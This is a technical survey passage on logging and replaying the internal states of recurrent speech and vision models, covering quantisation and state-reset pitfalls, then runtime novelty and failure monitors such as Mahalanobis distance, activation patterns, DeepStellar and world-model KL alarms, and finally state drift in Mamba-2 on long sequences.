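The last two lines of the loop depend on the product. Pipecat's code resets the state to zero every five seconds by the computer's clock. If an investigator feeds a recording through that code at ten times normal speed, the resets come every 50 seconds of audio instead of every five, and the log fills with states the live product never had. The timer also starts from zero, so the code discards the state after the first chunk.

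Larger speech systems from 2026 use the same arrangement. *VoxLock* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes a recurrent model that removes other people's voices from a phone call before speech recognition. The model consists of two ONNX graphs. The first runs once per call, on a three-second sample of the caller's voice. The second runs on every chunk of audio and also takes the first graph's results and the recurrent state as inputs. Restarting the model mid-call requires both those results and the state. *The Voice on the Line* (Zolkepli, 2026) describes a system for the same task, built from a transformer with some LSTM layers. In its CPU version, all calls in the program share one loaded model, and the program passes each call's own state in and out.

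### Exposing a tensor inside the graph

Reading an activation that is not already an output requires editing the graph. *Intermediate result inspection in ONNX models* (mayjs, 2023) adds an Identity operation, which copies a tensor unchanged, and declares the copy as a new output. The ONNX tutorial has a function that turns an intermediate result into an output. ONNX Runtime, a widely used program for running these graphs, has tools that do this for every activation at once and then collect the values over a set of inputs (ONNX Runtime, *Quantize ONNX Models*).

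With compilers for particular chips, the investigator must choose which internal values to read before compiling. Qualcomm's *Get intermediate layer outputs* describes an option to name a tensor when compiling, so that the tool saves it along with the normal outputs. NVIDIA's TensorRT turns a network into an "engine" for a specific graphics processor. In *Get intermediate layer output*, mfoglio asked on the company's forum how to read a hidden layer from an existing engine. The reply was that this could not be done while loading the engine, and that the layer had to be made a network output before rebuilding. NVIDIA's *Troubleshooting* gives the same instruction for the company's language-model software. Someone who has only the finished engine can't use this route, because rebuilding requires the original network.

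If the original PyTorch model is available, a *hook* is simpler. A hook is a function that PyTorch calls with a chosen layer's inputs and outputs whenever that layer runs. It doesn't change the model file. Researchers have used one to read the internal state of OpenVLA, a transformer that controls robot arms. Hooks work best in PyTorch's default "eager" mode, which runs one layer after another. Tools that depend on this mode can stop working on a compiled model. For example, the layer-by-layer error analysis in AMD's *Debugging quantization degradation in Quark* supports only eager mode.

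A standard LSTM layer that receives a whole sequence in one call returns the hidden activation for every step but the memory cell only for the last. The intermediate cells are never exposed as tensors, so neither a hook nor an extra output can reach them. Feeding the sequence one step at a time makes the layer return the cell after each step.

### Checking the instrumented model

Exposing a tensor can change the result. Compilers *fuse* operations, merging several into one so that the intermediate values never go to memory. A tensor marked as an output must go to memory, which prevents the compiler from merging operations across it and may slightly change the arithmetic. In January 2022, a TensorRT collaborator warned Slyne, a user looking for a faulty tensor, that marking every tensor as an output breaks fusion and might affect the final output. The collaborator suggested marking a few at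 a time to narrow the search.

A sensible first check is to run the unmodified model twice, because some software can give different outputs for the same input. Siddiqui ran one checkpoint twice on the same 265 recordings, and the number of transcription errors differed for 40 of them. A difference of that size between the original and the instrumented model would not show that the instrumentation had changed the model's behavior.

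The next check is to compare the two versions' outputs number by number. Zolkepli reports that the streaming ONNX version reproduces the PyTorch model to 124 dB, and that the server version, which runs mostly in half precision, agrees with the offline model to 69 dB. If these are the usual ratios of signal power to error power, the errors are about one part in 1.6 million and one part in 2,800 of the signal's amplitude. Both errors are close to the rounding limits of their number formats, so the code probably carries the state correctly.

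Matching outputs are weaker evidence about states, since most of a state's variation can leave the outputs unchanged. A stricter test is to save the state halfway through a recording, load it into a fresh copy of the model and continue. If the outputs then differ from those of the uninterrupted run, the saved state is missing something, such as Silero's 64 samples.

Scores on the real task can also reveal a difference between two implementations of a model. Zolkepli tested VoxLock 1.1.1 on a set of meeting recordings and found that the PyTorch script got 10.26% of words wrong, while the streaming ONNX package got 11.26% wrong. Siddiqui's report does not conflict with this, because it describes version 1.2.1, in which full-precision streaming matches a whole-file pass up to rounding. A probe fitted on one implementation would still need testing on the other.

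### Replaying, logging and labelling

A replay should start at the point in the call where the live model started processing audio. If the recording starts later, the replayed model has a blank state where the live model had minutes of history. VoxLock has this problem in normal use, because it lets audio through untouched until it has collected three seconds of the caller's speech. When it switches to filtering, it first runs the network over the call so far, up to 30 seconds, and discards that output, so the state includes the earlier audio. An investigator can warm up a replay in the same way.

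If the product is closed but seems to contain a public model, the investigator can replay the inputs through the public copy. The copy must have the same weights as the product. In a retrained copy, such as Chen and colleagues' version of Supercombo, the entries of the state need not correspond to anything in the original. The best evidence that the weights match is that the copy reproduces the product's logged probabilities over a long recording.

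The log also needs to record what the product did with each output. Zolkepli's plug-in lets audio through unfiltered whenever the server's reply would put the caller more than 40 ms behind. In a test with one call at a time, 33% of the audio reached the voice agent unfiltered, although the model had processed it well. This failure would not have appeared in a log of only states and model outputs.

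Each labelled failure needs a start and an end in the recording. For a voice activity detector, a failure might be that the caller spoke and the product registered no speech. Labelling automatically can introduce errors. Several speech datasets get their labels by aligning a transcript with the clean recording, which can mark the short pauses between words as silence, so a detector that sensibly treats those pauses as speech appears to fail.

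### What compilation and 8-bit numbers do to the tensors

Some tensors vanish on the way to the device. Many networks follow a convolution with batch normalisation, which rescales its result using fixed averages once training is over:

$$\gamma\,\frac{(Wx + b) - \mu}{s} + \beta = W'x + b', \qquad W' = \frac{\gamma W}{s}$$

A compiler can store $W'$ and $b'$ and drop the normalisation. The result is the same up to rounding, but the compiled model no longer computes $Wx + b$, so a probe fitted to it has no input.

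Laroche and Olsson (2026), in *Beyond Model Size*, folded normalisation in this way when they put LiSenNet, a small network that removes noise from speech, on a microcontroller with a neural accelerator. The original network has one GRU that runs along time and another that runs across the frequencies within a frame. The time GRU can run on the accelerator if the developer makes its hidden state an input and output of the graph. The frequency GRU could not run there, because writing out its 32 steps one by one added about 850 slicing operations and stalled the compiler. They replaced it with convolutions and trained the new network from scratch, so a probe from the original would have been useless on the network that ran on the device.

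Devices also store numbers more coarsely. In the 8-bit *quantisation* that ONNX Runtime documents, a stored whole number $q$ stands for the value

$$v = \text{scale} \times (q - \text{zero point})$$

For values between −1 and 1, the symmetric version has a scale of $2/255$, or about 0.0078, so rounding changes each entry by at most 0.0039. If the rounding errors were independent, a probe on 512 entries with weights of ±1 would typically have an error of about 0.05 in its sum, which is harmless. If every rounding error shifted the sum in the same direction, the total error could reach about 2.

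Errors in a recurrent state are more worrying because they carry over to the next step. Suppose a device runs the slow memory from the delay example, $h_t = 0.99h_{t-1} + 0.01u_t$ with $u$ held at 1, and rounds $h$ to 8 bits after every update. At first each update moves the state up by one level. Once $h$ reaches 0.61, the next update is smaller than half a level and rounds to zero. The full-precision state keeps climbing towards 1, but the device's state stays at 0.61, so an alarm set to go off at 0.7, based on the full-precision copy, would never go off on the device.

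Real systems vary in how exposed they are to this. VoxLock runs its recurrent layers in 8 bits and gets 5.11% word errors, against 4.95% in full precision. Zolkepli's GPU server runs most of the model in half precision but keeps the LSTMs in single precision, because an LSTM's cell adds up values over a whole call. Laroche and Olsson argue that such errors accumulate, which they give as a reason to prefer convolutions, whose buffers eventually flush an error out. On their own test set, however, an 8-bit model with a GRU along time scored 2.98 on a standard measure of speech quality, against 2.99 for its convolutional counterpart. Their test used separate utterances, so it doesn't show what happens after an hour.

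How the scale is chosen also affects the detection of unusual states. *Static* quantisation fixes it in advance from a sample of ordinary data. If an activation stayed between −4 and 4 in that sample and an unusual input drives it to 9, the device clips it to roughly 4, and a novelty score computed from the stored values misses most of the excursion. *Dynamic* quantisation, which ONNX Runtime generally recommends for recurrent models and transformers, avoids this clipping by recalculating the scale on each pass. The same stored integer then represents different values at different steps, so the log has to include the scale or the converted values.

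ONNX Runtime has functions that pair up the activations of the full-precision and quantised models to help find where they diverge, and a debugger from Google logs the differences between such pairs. Pairing becomes difficult if the tool optimises the graph while quantising it, so the ONNX Runtime documentation recommends optimising beforehand. It is safer to refit a probe, or at least recalibrate it, on states from the device version.

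### When state handling is the fault

The benchmark in *Window Size Matters* (Kumar, Srivastava and colleagues, October 2026) shows how easily a test program can produce a bad result. The researchers compared Silero with another neural detector, TEN, on 2,214 noisy recordings totaling about seven hours. They cut the audio into frames of 20 to 50 ms. Silero's software accepts nothing shorter than 512 samples, so they padded short frames with zeros. They split long frames into pieces and averaged the pieces' probabilities. They created one Silero instance per run and never reset its state, even between recordings. The AUROC here measures how well a detector separates speech frames from non-speech frames, not failures from non-failures.

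| Frame | How it reached Silero | Silero AUROC | TEN AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | 320 samples and 192 zeros | 0.627 | 0.916 |
| 30 ms | 480 samples and 32 zeros | 0.920 | 0.917 |
| 40 ms | split into pieces, then averaged | 0.803 | 0.918 |
| 50 ms | split into pieces, then averaged | 0.738 | 0.919 |

Kumar and colleagues list four possible causes of the poor scores: the zeros, the averaging, the state they never reset, and skipping Silero's usual post-processing. They did not test these separately, and they do not conclude that Silero is fragile.

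In their results, Silero had the best score in the table at 30 ms, where the state was not reset either, so carrying state from one file to the next cannot explain the collapse by itself. The zeros may still have done damage through the state. At 20 ms the network received 512 samples for every 320 real ones, so its state built up from audio with a silent gap in every frame. Separating these causes would take runs that change one factor at a time. They also propose a cleaner protocol, which resets the state for each file and feeds Silero only full chunks of 512 samples.

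A novelty score would probably have correctly flagged many of the states in the 20 ms run as unusual, but an investigator could have mistaken the cause and reported that Silero fails on noisy speech. If the state is never reset, each file's result also depends on the file before it, so the order of the recordings can affect the findings.

The same kind of problem can affect customers. A user of LiveKit, a platform for voice agents, posted *Bundled inference.VAD false negative depends on 32 ms window alignment* after an agent failed to respond to a clearly audible caller. The bundled Silero model needed a probability of 0.5 to register speech. In a replay of the whole call, the probability for the utterance peaked at 0.139. Starting from a fresh state with the same chunk boundaries raised the peak to 0.471, and also moving the boundaries by 8 ms raised it to 0.979. Moving the boundaries while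 keeping the history never raised it above 0.5. This is one utterance in one user's unreviewed report, but the user varied the history and the alignment separately and found that both affected detection.

The reply attributed this behaviour to Silero's design, not to a bug in LiveKit. It added that the live system does not pass a whole call through one instance, so the agent may have acted on a number other than 0.139. It advised against resetting between the caller's turns. ai-coustics' *Streams and state*, the manual for a competing product, recommends a reset whenever the audio is interrupted or a new call begins, and warns that speech detection can be wrong without one. Pipecat's five-second timer is a third policy. A replay has to follow the policy of the product under investigation.

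Streams can also contaminate each other. In *Getting inconsistent outputs on passing multiple audio chunks parallelly*, a user reported gibberish transcripts when about four clients connected at once. The answer was that Silero keeps internal state, so each stream needs its own instance or its own stored state. To test for contamination, ai-coustics suggests running two streams separately, then at the same time, and comparing each stream's two outputs.

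### Limits on access

The vendor of a hosted model runs the network on its own servers and returns only outputs. The customer can label failures and build a monitor on inputs and outputs, but can't read the model's state. When Siddiqui compared VoxLock with commercial voice filters, Krisp's models were available only as outputs the company had published for its own benchmark, and Sanas's ran through a cloud service. Even software on the customer's own machine can become unavailable. Siddiqui no longer had the key for ai-coustics' filters when testing on a second set of recordings, so the comparison with them on those recordings is missing.

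Software that runs locally may still hide the model. LiveKit compiles its detector into a binary that does not show the model's version, and the person who replied on the forum had to infer it from the 512-sample chunks. A vendor may also encrypt the weights and decrypt them only in memory. ai-coustics documents calls that let a customer clear the state and read the speech decision, but none that return the state. It may be technically possible to extract the state, but a licence can forbid this, and some licences restrict even ordinary use. NVIDIA's speech enhancer in Zolkepli's comparison, for example, is for research only.

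An investigator with full access to the weights may still lack the training data. Computing a novelty score requires a sample of normal states, and TEN's developers have not disclosed what they trained on. The investigator can instead collect states from ordinary use at the deployment site, but the score then measures how unusual a state is for that site rather than how far it is from the states the training data would produce.

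The storage needed for logging depends mostly on the size of the state. Silero's 256 numbers take 1,024 bytes per chunk in single precision, exactly as much as the chunk's 512 samples of 16-bit audio. An operator that may lawfully store people's calls can therefore keep the audio instead, which lets the investigator recompute any activation later. Zolkepli's largest released model keeps 115 MB of state per call, mainly keys and values for the last ten seconds. Copying all of it at every 20 ms step would produce almost 6 GB a second, and saving only the new entries would still produce about 40 GB an hour.

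Some services keep no recurrent state between requests. Altwlkany, Delalić and colleagues (2024), in *A Recurrent Neural Network Approach to the Answering Machine Detection Problem*, considered two ways to serve a GRU that decides whether a person or a machine has answered a call. One keeps the state in memory and reserves a whole model for each call. They recommend the other, which stores the features of every audio frame and reruns the GRU over all of them whenever a new frame arrives. The stored features are enough to rebuild every past state of the GRU, so an investigator should ask the operator to keep them.

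## Detecting states unlike those seen in training

An operator who has just started logging states may have no recorded failures with which to fit a failure probe, but a novelty score needs only ordinary states. The investigator fits a description to a set of reference states and measures how poorly each new state matches it. The kinds of unusual state that the score detects depend on the description.

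### Distance and density

The simplest description is the average $\mu$ of the reference states and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. The *Mahalanobis distance* of a new state $h$ is

$$d(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)}$$

Suppose a state has two entries, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The state (1, 1) has a squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean of $(1 + 1 - 1.8)/0.19 \approx 1.05$, or a distance of 1.03. For (1, −1), the squared distance is $(1 + 1 + 1.8)/0.19 = 20$, or a distance of 4.47. The state (1, −1) is farther from the mean because the entries normally rise and fall together. Alarms on the separate entries would treat the two states alike, since every entry is one standard deviation from its mean in both.

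Ordinary distances grow with the size of the state. The average squared distance of the reference states is about equal to the number of entries, so an ordinary state of 512 entries lies at a distance of roughly 22.6. The alarm threshold should therefore come from reference states held back from the fit. The covariance matrix for a 512-entry state has 131,328 different numbers to estimate, and consecutive states from one recording are often near copies of each other, so a long log may contain much less evidence than the same number of independent states would. Investigators often add a small constant to the diagonal of $\Sigma$ to stop directions that barely varied in the reference set from dominating the score.

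A single average works badly when the states form clusters. For example, one entry of a voice activity detector's state might stay near −3 in silence and near 3 in speech, with a standard deviation of 0.5 around each. A value of 0 would be at distance zero from the average, although no reference state is near it. Its distance to the nearest stored reference state would be about 3, so this measure would flag it as unusual. A *Gaussian mixture* can also flag it, without storing every state. It describes the reference set as several bell-shaped clusters and scores a state by its negative log density. Here, the value 0 is six standard deviations from both clusters, so it scores high. Researchers have also applied mixture scores to the activations of driving networks.

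The reference states also need to come from about the same point in a sequence as the new ones. A detector's state just after a reset to zero will look unusual beside states from the middle of a call, and some states grow as a sequence gets longer, as in the state-space model Mamba-2.

### Stored activation patterns

A monitor can also look up stored activation patterns instead of measuring a distance. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) built such a monitor for image classifiers that use ReLUs. For each unit in a layer near the output, they recorded a 1 if its value was positive and a 0 if it was zero, so each image produced a pattern of bits. After training, they ran the training images through the network again and stored the patterns of correctly classified images by class. In use, the monitor warns if a new image's pattern is not among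 those stored for the predicted class.

An exact match is too strict, so Cheng and colleagues added a tolerance based on *Hamming distance*, the number of bits in which two patterns differ. In their traffic-sign network, they monitored the 21 units of an 84-unit layer that had the most influence on the class score. With 21 bits, a tolerance of 3 expands one stored pattern into 1,562 accepted ones. They raised the tolerance step by step on labelled validation images until a warning was likely to mean an error, so choosing the tolerance requires examples of failures, even though building the monitor does not.

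| Network | Tolerance | Images flagged | Flagged images that were misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% |
| Handwritten digits | 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% |
| Handwritten digits | 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% |
| Traffic signs | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| Traffic signs | 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% |
| Traffic signs | 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| Traffic signs | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

The traffic-sign monitor covered only the stop sign. At tolerance 3, 54.54% of the flagged images were misclassified, far above the network's 3.27% error rate on all validation images. But the number of cases seems to be tiny. Cheng and colleagues give no counts, though all four rows of results fit a set of 240 images, with 11 flagged and 6 of those misclassified at tolerance 3. By the same arithmetic, the monitor flagged 79 images at tolerance 0, of which 8 were misclassified. Raising the tolerance from 0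 to 3 would then have removed 66 false alarms and lost two detected errors.

The trade-off was worse for the digit network. Raising the tolerance from 0 to 2 made the monitor's warnings three times as reliable but reduced the share of errors it flagged from about 69% to 16%. These shares are inferred from the table and the network's misclassification rate of 1.19%.

Cheng and colleagues stress that a warning always means that no correctly classified training image produced a pattern within the tolerance. They consider this guarantee useful for certifying safety-critical systems. However, a warning does not guarantee that the image was misclassified, and nearly half of the stop-sign images flagged at tolerance 3 were classified correctly.

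Recording each entry as a bit, on or off, suits ReLUs better than a GRU, whose entries have no natural point at which they switch off. In *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks with Bayesian Approximation*, Berthier, Alshareef and colleagues (2021) used intervals instead. They reduced each layer of a feed-forward network to a few features, divided each feature's range into intervals, and estimated the probability of each interval given the intervals in the layer before. Their monitor can flag an input that produces a rare combination of intervals, and can compare the network's long-term behaviour with its behaviour on the training data.

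### Topological Uncertainty

Lacombe, Ike and colleagues (2021), in *Topological Uncertainty*, provided an early demonstration that a classifier's confidence can stay near 1 while an internal measure moves. Their score uses the connections between layers. If unit $i$ has activation $x_i$ and the weight from it to unit $j$ in the next layer is $W_{ij}$, the connection has strength $|W_{ij}x_i|$. For each pair of neighbouring layers, they keep the strongest set of connections that joins all the units without forming a loop, and sort the $N$ strengths from largest to smallest. They then compare this list $w$ with the average list $\bar w$ for training examples of the predicted class:

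$$\text{Dist} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (w_i - \bar w_i)^2}$$

Topological Uncertainty is the mean of these distances over the layers. Sorting removes the information about which connections were strong, so two inputs that activate different parts of the network at the same strengths get the same score.

In the main demonstration, Lacombe and colleagues took 1,000 test images of handwritten digits and flipped up to 500 random pixels in each. As they flipped more pixels, Topological Uncertainty rose and accuracy fell sharply, but the network's confidence stayed very close to 1. They found the same relation with other shifts and networks, but caution that it is not guaranteed to hold in general.

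A second experiment connected the score to accuracy. The researchers trained 45 networks, each to distinguish one pair of digits, and then gave all of them unlabelled images of one pair. The five networks with the lowest uncertainty on those images were on average 14.8 percentage points more accurate than the five with the highest. When the researchers ranked the networks by confidence instead, the difference was 6.6 points.

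Their evidence on unfamiliar inputs is more mixed. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, they used AUROC to measure how well each score separated familiar images from other kinds, not how well it detected failures. Topological Uncertainty scored 0.947 on handwritten digits, 0.658 on photographed house numbers and 0.573 on textures, while confidence scored 0.583, 0.276 and 0.326. An AUROC far below 0.5 means that confidence responded to the change, but in the wrong direction. With its ranking reversed, confidence would have scored 0.724 on house numbers and 0.674 on textures, ahead of Topological Uncertainty on both. Nobody could have known in advance to reverse it, but the result is weaker evidence for Topological Uncertainty than if confidence had contained no signal.

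Later studies, such as those by Shin and Kim and by Gogulapati, tested whether other internal distances could detect errors rather than unfamiliar inputs, and found small benefits or none.

### Spectral differences between layers

*Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (Arunan J, July 2026) claims a surprisingly large gain. The method takes activations from five places in a ResNet-50 image classifier and reduces each set to 112 numbers that describe its frequency content, its variation at different scales, and simple statistics such as the mean and variance. A GRU then processes the five sets of numbers and outputs a probability that the classifier is wrong. Because the GRU is trained on labelled errors, including errors on rotated, noisy and deliberately attacked images, it detects failures rather than scoring how novel an input is.

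On CIFAR-10, the detector had a mean AUROC of 0.790 across three training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.253, while most confidence-based methods scored between 0.50 and 0.55. The three runs scored 0.909, 0.500 and 0.962, so one of the detectors was no better than guessing. On ResNet-18, a smaller network, the method scored only 0.519.

The proposed explanation is "spectral drift", a change in frequency content from one layer to the next that is larger when the classifier is wrong. The average drift was 6.99 for errors and 6.86 for correct predictions, a difference of 0.16 standard deviations ($d = 0.16$). If both groups followed bell curves of equal width, this difference alone would give an AUROC of about 0.55. In the run that Arunan J analysed in detail, removing the frequency features from the detector raised its score from 0.909 to 0.958. Arunan J warns that the two versions were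 trained for different lengths of time, but the comparison does not support the idea that spectral drift drives the result.

The baseline scores are also odd. Maximum softmax probability scored 0.505, although Gogulapati measured 0.923 for the same kind of score on the same dataset with a different network. Mahalanobis distance scored 0.327, well below chance. The networks, the choice of images or the evaluation may have put the standard methods at an unusual disadvantage. The errors used to train the detector and those used to test it also both came from the validation set, and the paper doesn't describe keeping them separate, so the good runs may partly reflect examples the detector was trained on.

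The detector contains a GRU, but the GRU's five steps are five depths in a network that processes a single image. The detector has no memory of earlier images, so its results provide little evidence about how a state changes over time.

### Discretised states and their transitions

A state can be ordinary in itself and still be a strange successor to the state before it. In 2019, Du, Xie and colleagues, in *DeepStellar*, built a description of recurrent networks that includes such transitions, using a scheme that had appeared in *DeepCruiser* (2018). They ran training sequences through a network and recorded all its states. They then reduced the states to their $k$ largest principal components and cut each component into $m$ equal intervals. Every state falls into one cell of the resulting grid, so a recording becomes a path from cell to cell. The probability of a move from cell $a$ to cell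 $b$ is

$$\Pr(a \to b) = \frac{\text{number of training moves from } a \text{ to } b}{\text{number of training moves out of } a}$$

These probabilities give a simple novelty score for each move, $-\ln \Pr(a \to b)$. A move that followed half of the visits to $a$ scores 0.7, and one that followed one visit in a thousand scores 6.9. An unseen move would score infinity, so the investigator assigns it a small probability.

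Du and colleagues compared two paths by the share of cells, or of moves, that they had in common. The paths for the recordings "this book is about science" and "this book is about literature" shared 71% of their combined cells and 64% of their combined moves. To check a suspicious recording, the method has a speech synthesiser read out the network's transcript and compares the path of the synthetic recording with that of the original. If an attacker has altered the audio to force a false transcript, the two paths should differ more than usual.

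With this method they detected 89% of attacks on a speech recogniser and 97% of those on image classifiers that used an LSTM or a GRU. Such results on real recurrent states are rare in this literature. However, they fitted the final classifier to known attacks, so the method needs labelled examples. The speech recogniser was DeepSpeech 0.1.1, whose LSTM processes each recording both forwards and backwards, so its states depend on later audio and aren't available live.

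The size of the grid matters as much as the Hamming tolerance did. Du and colleagues made slightly altered copies of recordings and checked whether recordings with similar paths also had similar transcripts. For DeepSpeech 0.1.1, with six components and ten intervals, the correlation between path similarity and transcript difference was, as expected, negative, at −0.54. With forty intervals it weakened to −0.06. The finer grid had 15.8 million occupied cells, so even closely related recordings seldom shared one.

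A grid built on the largest principal components would also miss most of what drives the output in an oblique network like those of Schuessler and colleagues. In *DeepCover*, Golshanrad and Faghih (2024) object that both the compression and the fixed grid can lose patterns in the data. They group states by k-means clustering, which places the groups where the states lie. *DeepSeer* (2023) keeps the compression but replaces the grid with a Gaussian mixture.

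Golshanrad and Faghih also trained a tree-based model to predict errors from the clusters and the moves between them. Its AUROC exceeded 0.80 on handwritten digits and short spoken commands. This model, too, learns from known errors, and an AUROC of 0.80 does not by itself show that it predicts errors better than the network's own confidence does.

### When a world model's prediction fails

Some recurrent models predict their own next state, so they need no separate description of normal states. A *world model* is a network that learns how an environment responds to actions, usually so that an agent can plan or practise inside the model. DreamerV2, for example, keeps a recurrent history $h_t$ and uses it to predict a distribution over $z_t$, a compact description of the next image. When the image $x_t$ arrives, DreamerV2 computes an updated distribution from both $h_t$ and $x_t$. The two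 distributions should be close if the environment behaves as it did in training.

Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, turned the gap into an alarm. They measure it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Writing $q$ for the updated distribution $p(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$ and $h_0$ for an empty history, the alarm goes off when

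$$\text{KL}[q \,\|\, p(z_t \mid h_t)] > \text{KL}[q \,\|\, p(z_t \mid h_0)] - \text{KL}[q \,\|\, p(z_t \mid h_0, x_t)]$$

The left side is the gap. The right side is the limit, which measures how much the current image improves on a guess made with no history and no image. For illustration, a gap of 0.2 against a limit of $3.0 - 0.5 = 2.5$ would be normal. If a sudden change raised the gap to 4.0 and made the image harder to interpret, the limit might drop to $3.0 - 2.0 = 1.0$, and the alarm would go off. The limit comes from the model, so the user has no threshold to tune.

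The researchers trained agents in simulated environments, changed the environments without retraining the agents, and recorded 300 episodes for each change. AUROC in the table measures how well the gap separates changed from unchanged conditions.

| Environment and change | AUROC | Average error in alarm time (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway, cars become invisible | at least 0.99 | at most 0.01 |
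| Seaquest, oxygen becomes unlimited | at least 0.99 | at most 0.01 |
| Seaquest, gravity changes | 0.949 | 45.8 |
| Boxing, "OneArm" variant | 0.708 | 52.6 |
| Walker, mild noise | 0.573 | 17.6 |
| Quadruped, higher damping | 0.507 | 112.9 |

The method had a false-positive rate of at most 1% in every unchanged environment. It detected abrupt visible changes very well but did no better than guessing when the simulated quadruped's damping changed. RIQN, a method that uses a separate group of networks to predict observations, often detected changes sooner on a pole-balancing task, with average delays of about 2 to 6 steps compared with 3 to 52 for the first method. But its false-positive rate there was as high as 68%.

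Zollicoffer and colleagues also tried the alarm on a transformer world model playing Freeway. The alarm's AUROC ranged from 0.681 to 0.876 over three changes, compared with at least 0.985 for the recurrent DreamerV2. They attribute the slower detection to situations that were too rare in the transformer's training data, so the comparison does not show that recurrence itself helps.

This alarm needs a model that predicts its next latent state, which a voice activity detector normally does not do. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025) instead adds a separate network to a world model. This network is an autoencoder, which learns to compress and rebuild its input. It reconstructs each predicted state, and a poor reconstruction indicates that the state is unlike the training data. The planner penalizes reconstruction error, so it tends to avoid actions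 whose predicted results are unfamiliar.

### Novelty without failure and failure without novelty

Several of the best detections above may have nothing to do with failure. Unlimited oxygen should make Seaquest easier, since the player's submarine no longer has to surface for air, but the monitor detected that change nearly perfectly. Zollicoffer and colleagues describe another case, in which an agent had learned to walk through a door from left to right and had hardly ever seen the door from behind. The monitor treated that view as new, although it was part of the original environment, because what counts as novel depends on where the agent happened to go in training. In a test where the real change was a disabled goal, the monitor's accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.91 after they retrained the agent from both sides of the door.

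A single odd state doesn't show that the environment has changed, because it could be a rare event. Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, argue that telling the two apart takes several samples. They train a small classifier to guess which of two samples is more recent. If nothing has changed, it is right half the time. A score starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.46 after each correct guess and by 0.54 after each wrong one. Without a shift, the score has at most a 1% chance of reaching the alarm level of 100. Even if every guess is correct, an alarm takes 13 episodes.

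Luo and colleagues worked with camera images, though the method accepts any features. They give a good reason to watch for shifts that have not yet caused a failure. Engineers often build systems to compensate for errors in single components, so performance can look normal until several drift at once and the system can no longer compensate.

These monitors have more trouble detecting failures that produce no unusual internal states. In *Deephys*, Sarkar, Groth and colleagues (2023) trained a feed-forward network on handwritten digits, each digit in its own colour, and then swapped the colours between digits. Two units that had responded to colour in training now responded to the wrong digits, and their strongest activations still reached 83.5% and 91% of the training level. A unit that responded to shape reached only 71.3%. An alarm for unusually weak activations would have flagged only the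 unit that was still tracking the digit's shape.

A monitor that compares units might do better. A colour unit and a shape unit that normally agree would now disagree, as in the state (1, −1) in the Mahalanobis example. But this works only if the network still represents shape strongly enough for the conflict to appear. If it has learned to rely on colour alone, a green 5 produces much the same activations as the green 0s it was trained on, so the network gives the wrong answer and the monitor detects nothing unusual.

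## State drift on sequences longer than those in training

A long text can put a language model in a state it never reached in training, even if every word is ordinary. Checking each new word would not reveal this, because only the state is unusual.

A state that adds up its inputs shows how this happens:

$$h_t = h_{t-1} + x_t, \qquad h_0 = 0$$

Suppose the state is the sum of independent inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The variances add, so after $t$ steps the state has variance $t$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{t}$. The standard deviation doubles from 45.3 at step 2,048 to 90.5 at step 8,192, even though the distribution of the inputs stays the same. About one state in twenty has an absolute value above 90 at step 2,048, compared with about one in three at step 8,192. If the training sequences ended at step 2,048, the output head was trained on few states this large.

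A forgetting factor $a$ below 1 puts a limit on the spread. With $h_t = a h_{t-1} + x_t$, the variance is

$$\frac{1 - a^{2t}}{1 - a^2}$$

which never exceeds $1/(1-a^2)$. For $a = 0.999$ the standard deviation levels off at 22.4 and is already 22.2 at step 2,048, so longer sequences bring almost nothing new. For $a = 0.9999$ the limit is 70.7, but the standard deviation is only 41.0 at step 2,048 and reaches 63.5 at step 8,192. That state is bounded too, but training that ends at step 2,048 does not show the model how large it will become.

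The entries in a GRU's state stay between −1 and 1, so they can't grow like this. An LSTM's memory cell can grow if the gate on its old contents stays close to 1. This is one more reason to check when a streaming product resets its state. The best measurements come from Mamba-2, a state-space language model that divides each layer's state into parallel parts called heads.

### The unexplored states hypothesis

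Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, measured the state of the official Mamba-2 checkpoint with 130 million parameters. The state's spread, computed over all layers, was almost twice as large at position 8,192 as at position 2,048, where the training sequences ended. The growth came from particular heads in particular layers, while most heads stayed fairly steady. The state as a whole therefore did not behave like a random walk, although its spread grew by a similar ratio.

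The outputs deteriorated as well. Prediction quality is usually measured by *perplexity*, the exponential of the average negative log-probability the model gave to the token (word or piece of a word) that came next, so lower is better. More context should make prediction easier, so Buitrago Ruiz and Gu consider a model able to handle long sequences only if its perplexity at later positions never rises above its lowest value within the training length. Several official Mamba checkpoints failed this test.

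According to the *unexplored states hypothesis*, a recurrent model fails on long sequences if training exposed it to only some of the states that its own updates would eventually produce, and if it trained long enough to overfit to those states. Two further results fit this hypothesis. Models trained on shorter sequences failed more badly, and an 85M-parameter model trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens could at first handle longer ones, but began to fail on them after training on about 7.5 times as much text as a common rule recommends for its size.

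### Effective Remembrance

To find out how much the distant past affects a prediction, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu ran the model twice, once on the whole text and once on only the end of it. If $q(\cdot \mid x_{0:T})$ is the model's distribution over the next token given the whole text, and $q(\cdot \mid x_{t:T})$ is its distribution when it starts from an empty state at position $t$, then

$$\text{EffRem}_T(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{v} \left| q(v \mid x_{0:T}) - q(v \mid x_{t:T}) \right|$$

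where the sum covers every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The result is 0 if the tokens before $t$ make no difference and 1 if the two predictions have nothing in common. For example, with a vocabulary of three tokens, predictions of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) give an Effective Remembrance of 0.3.

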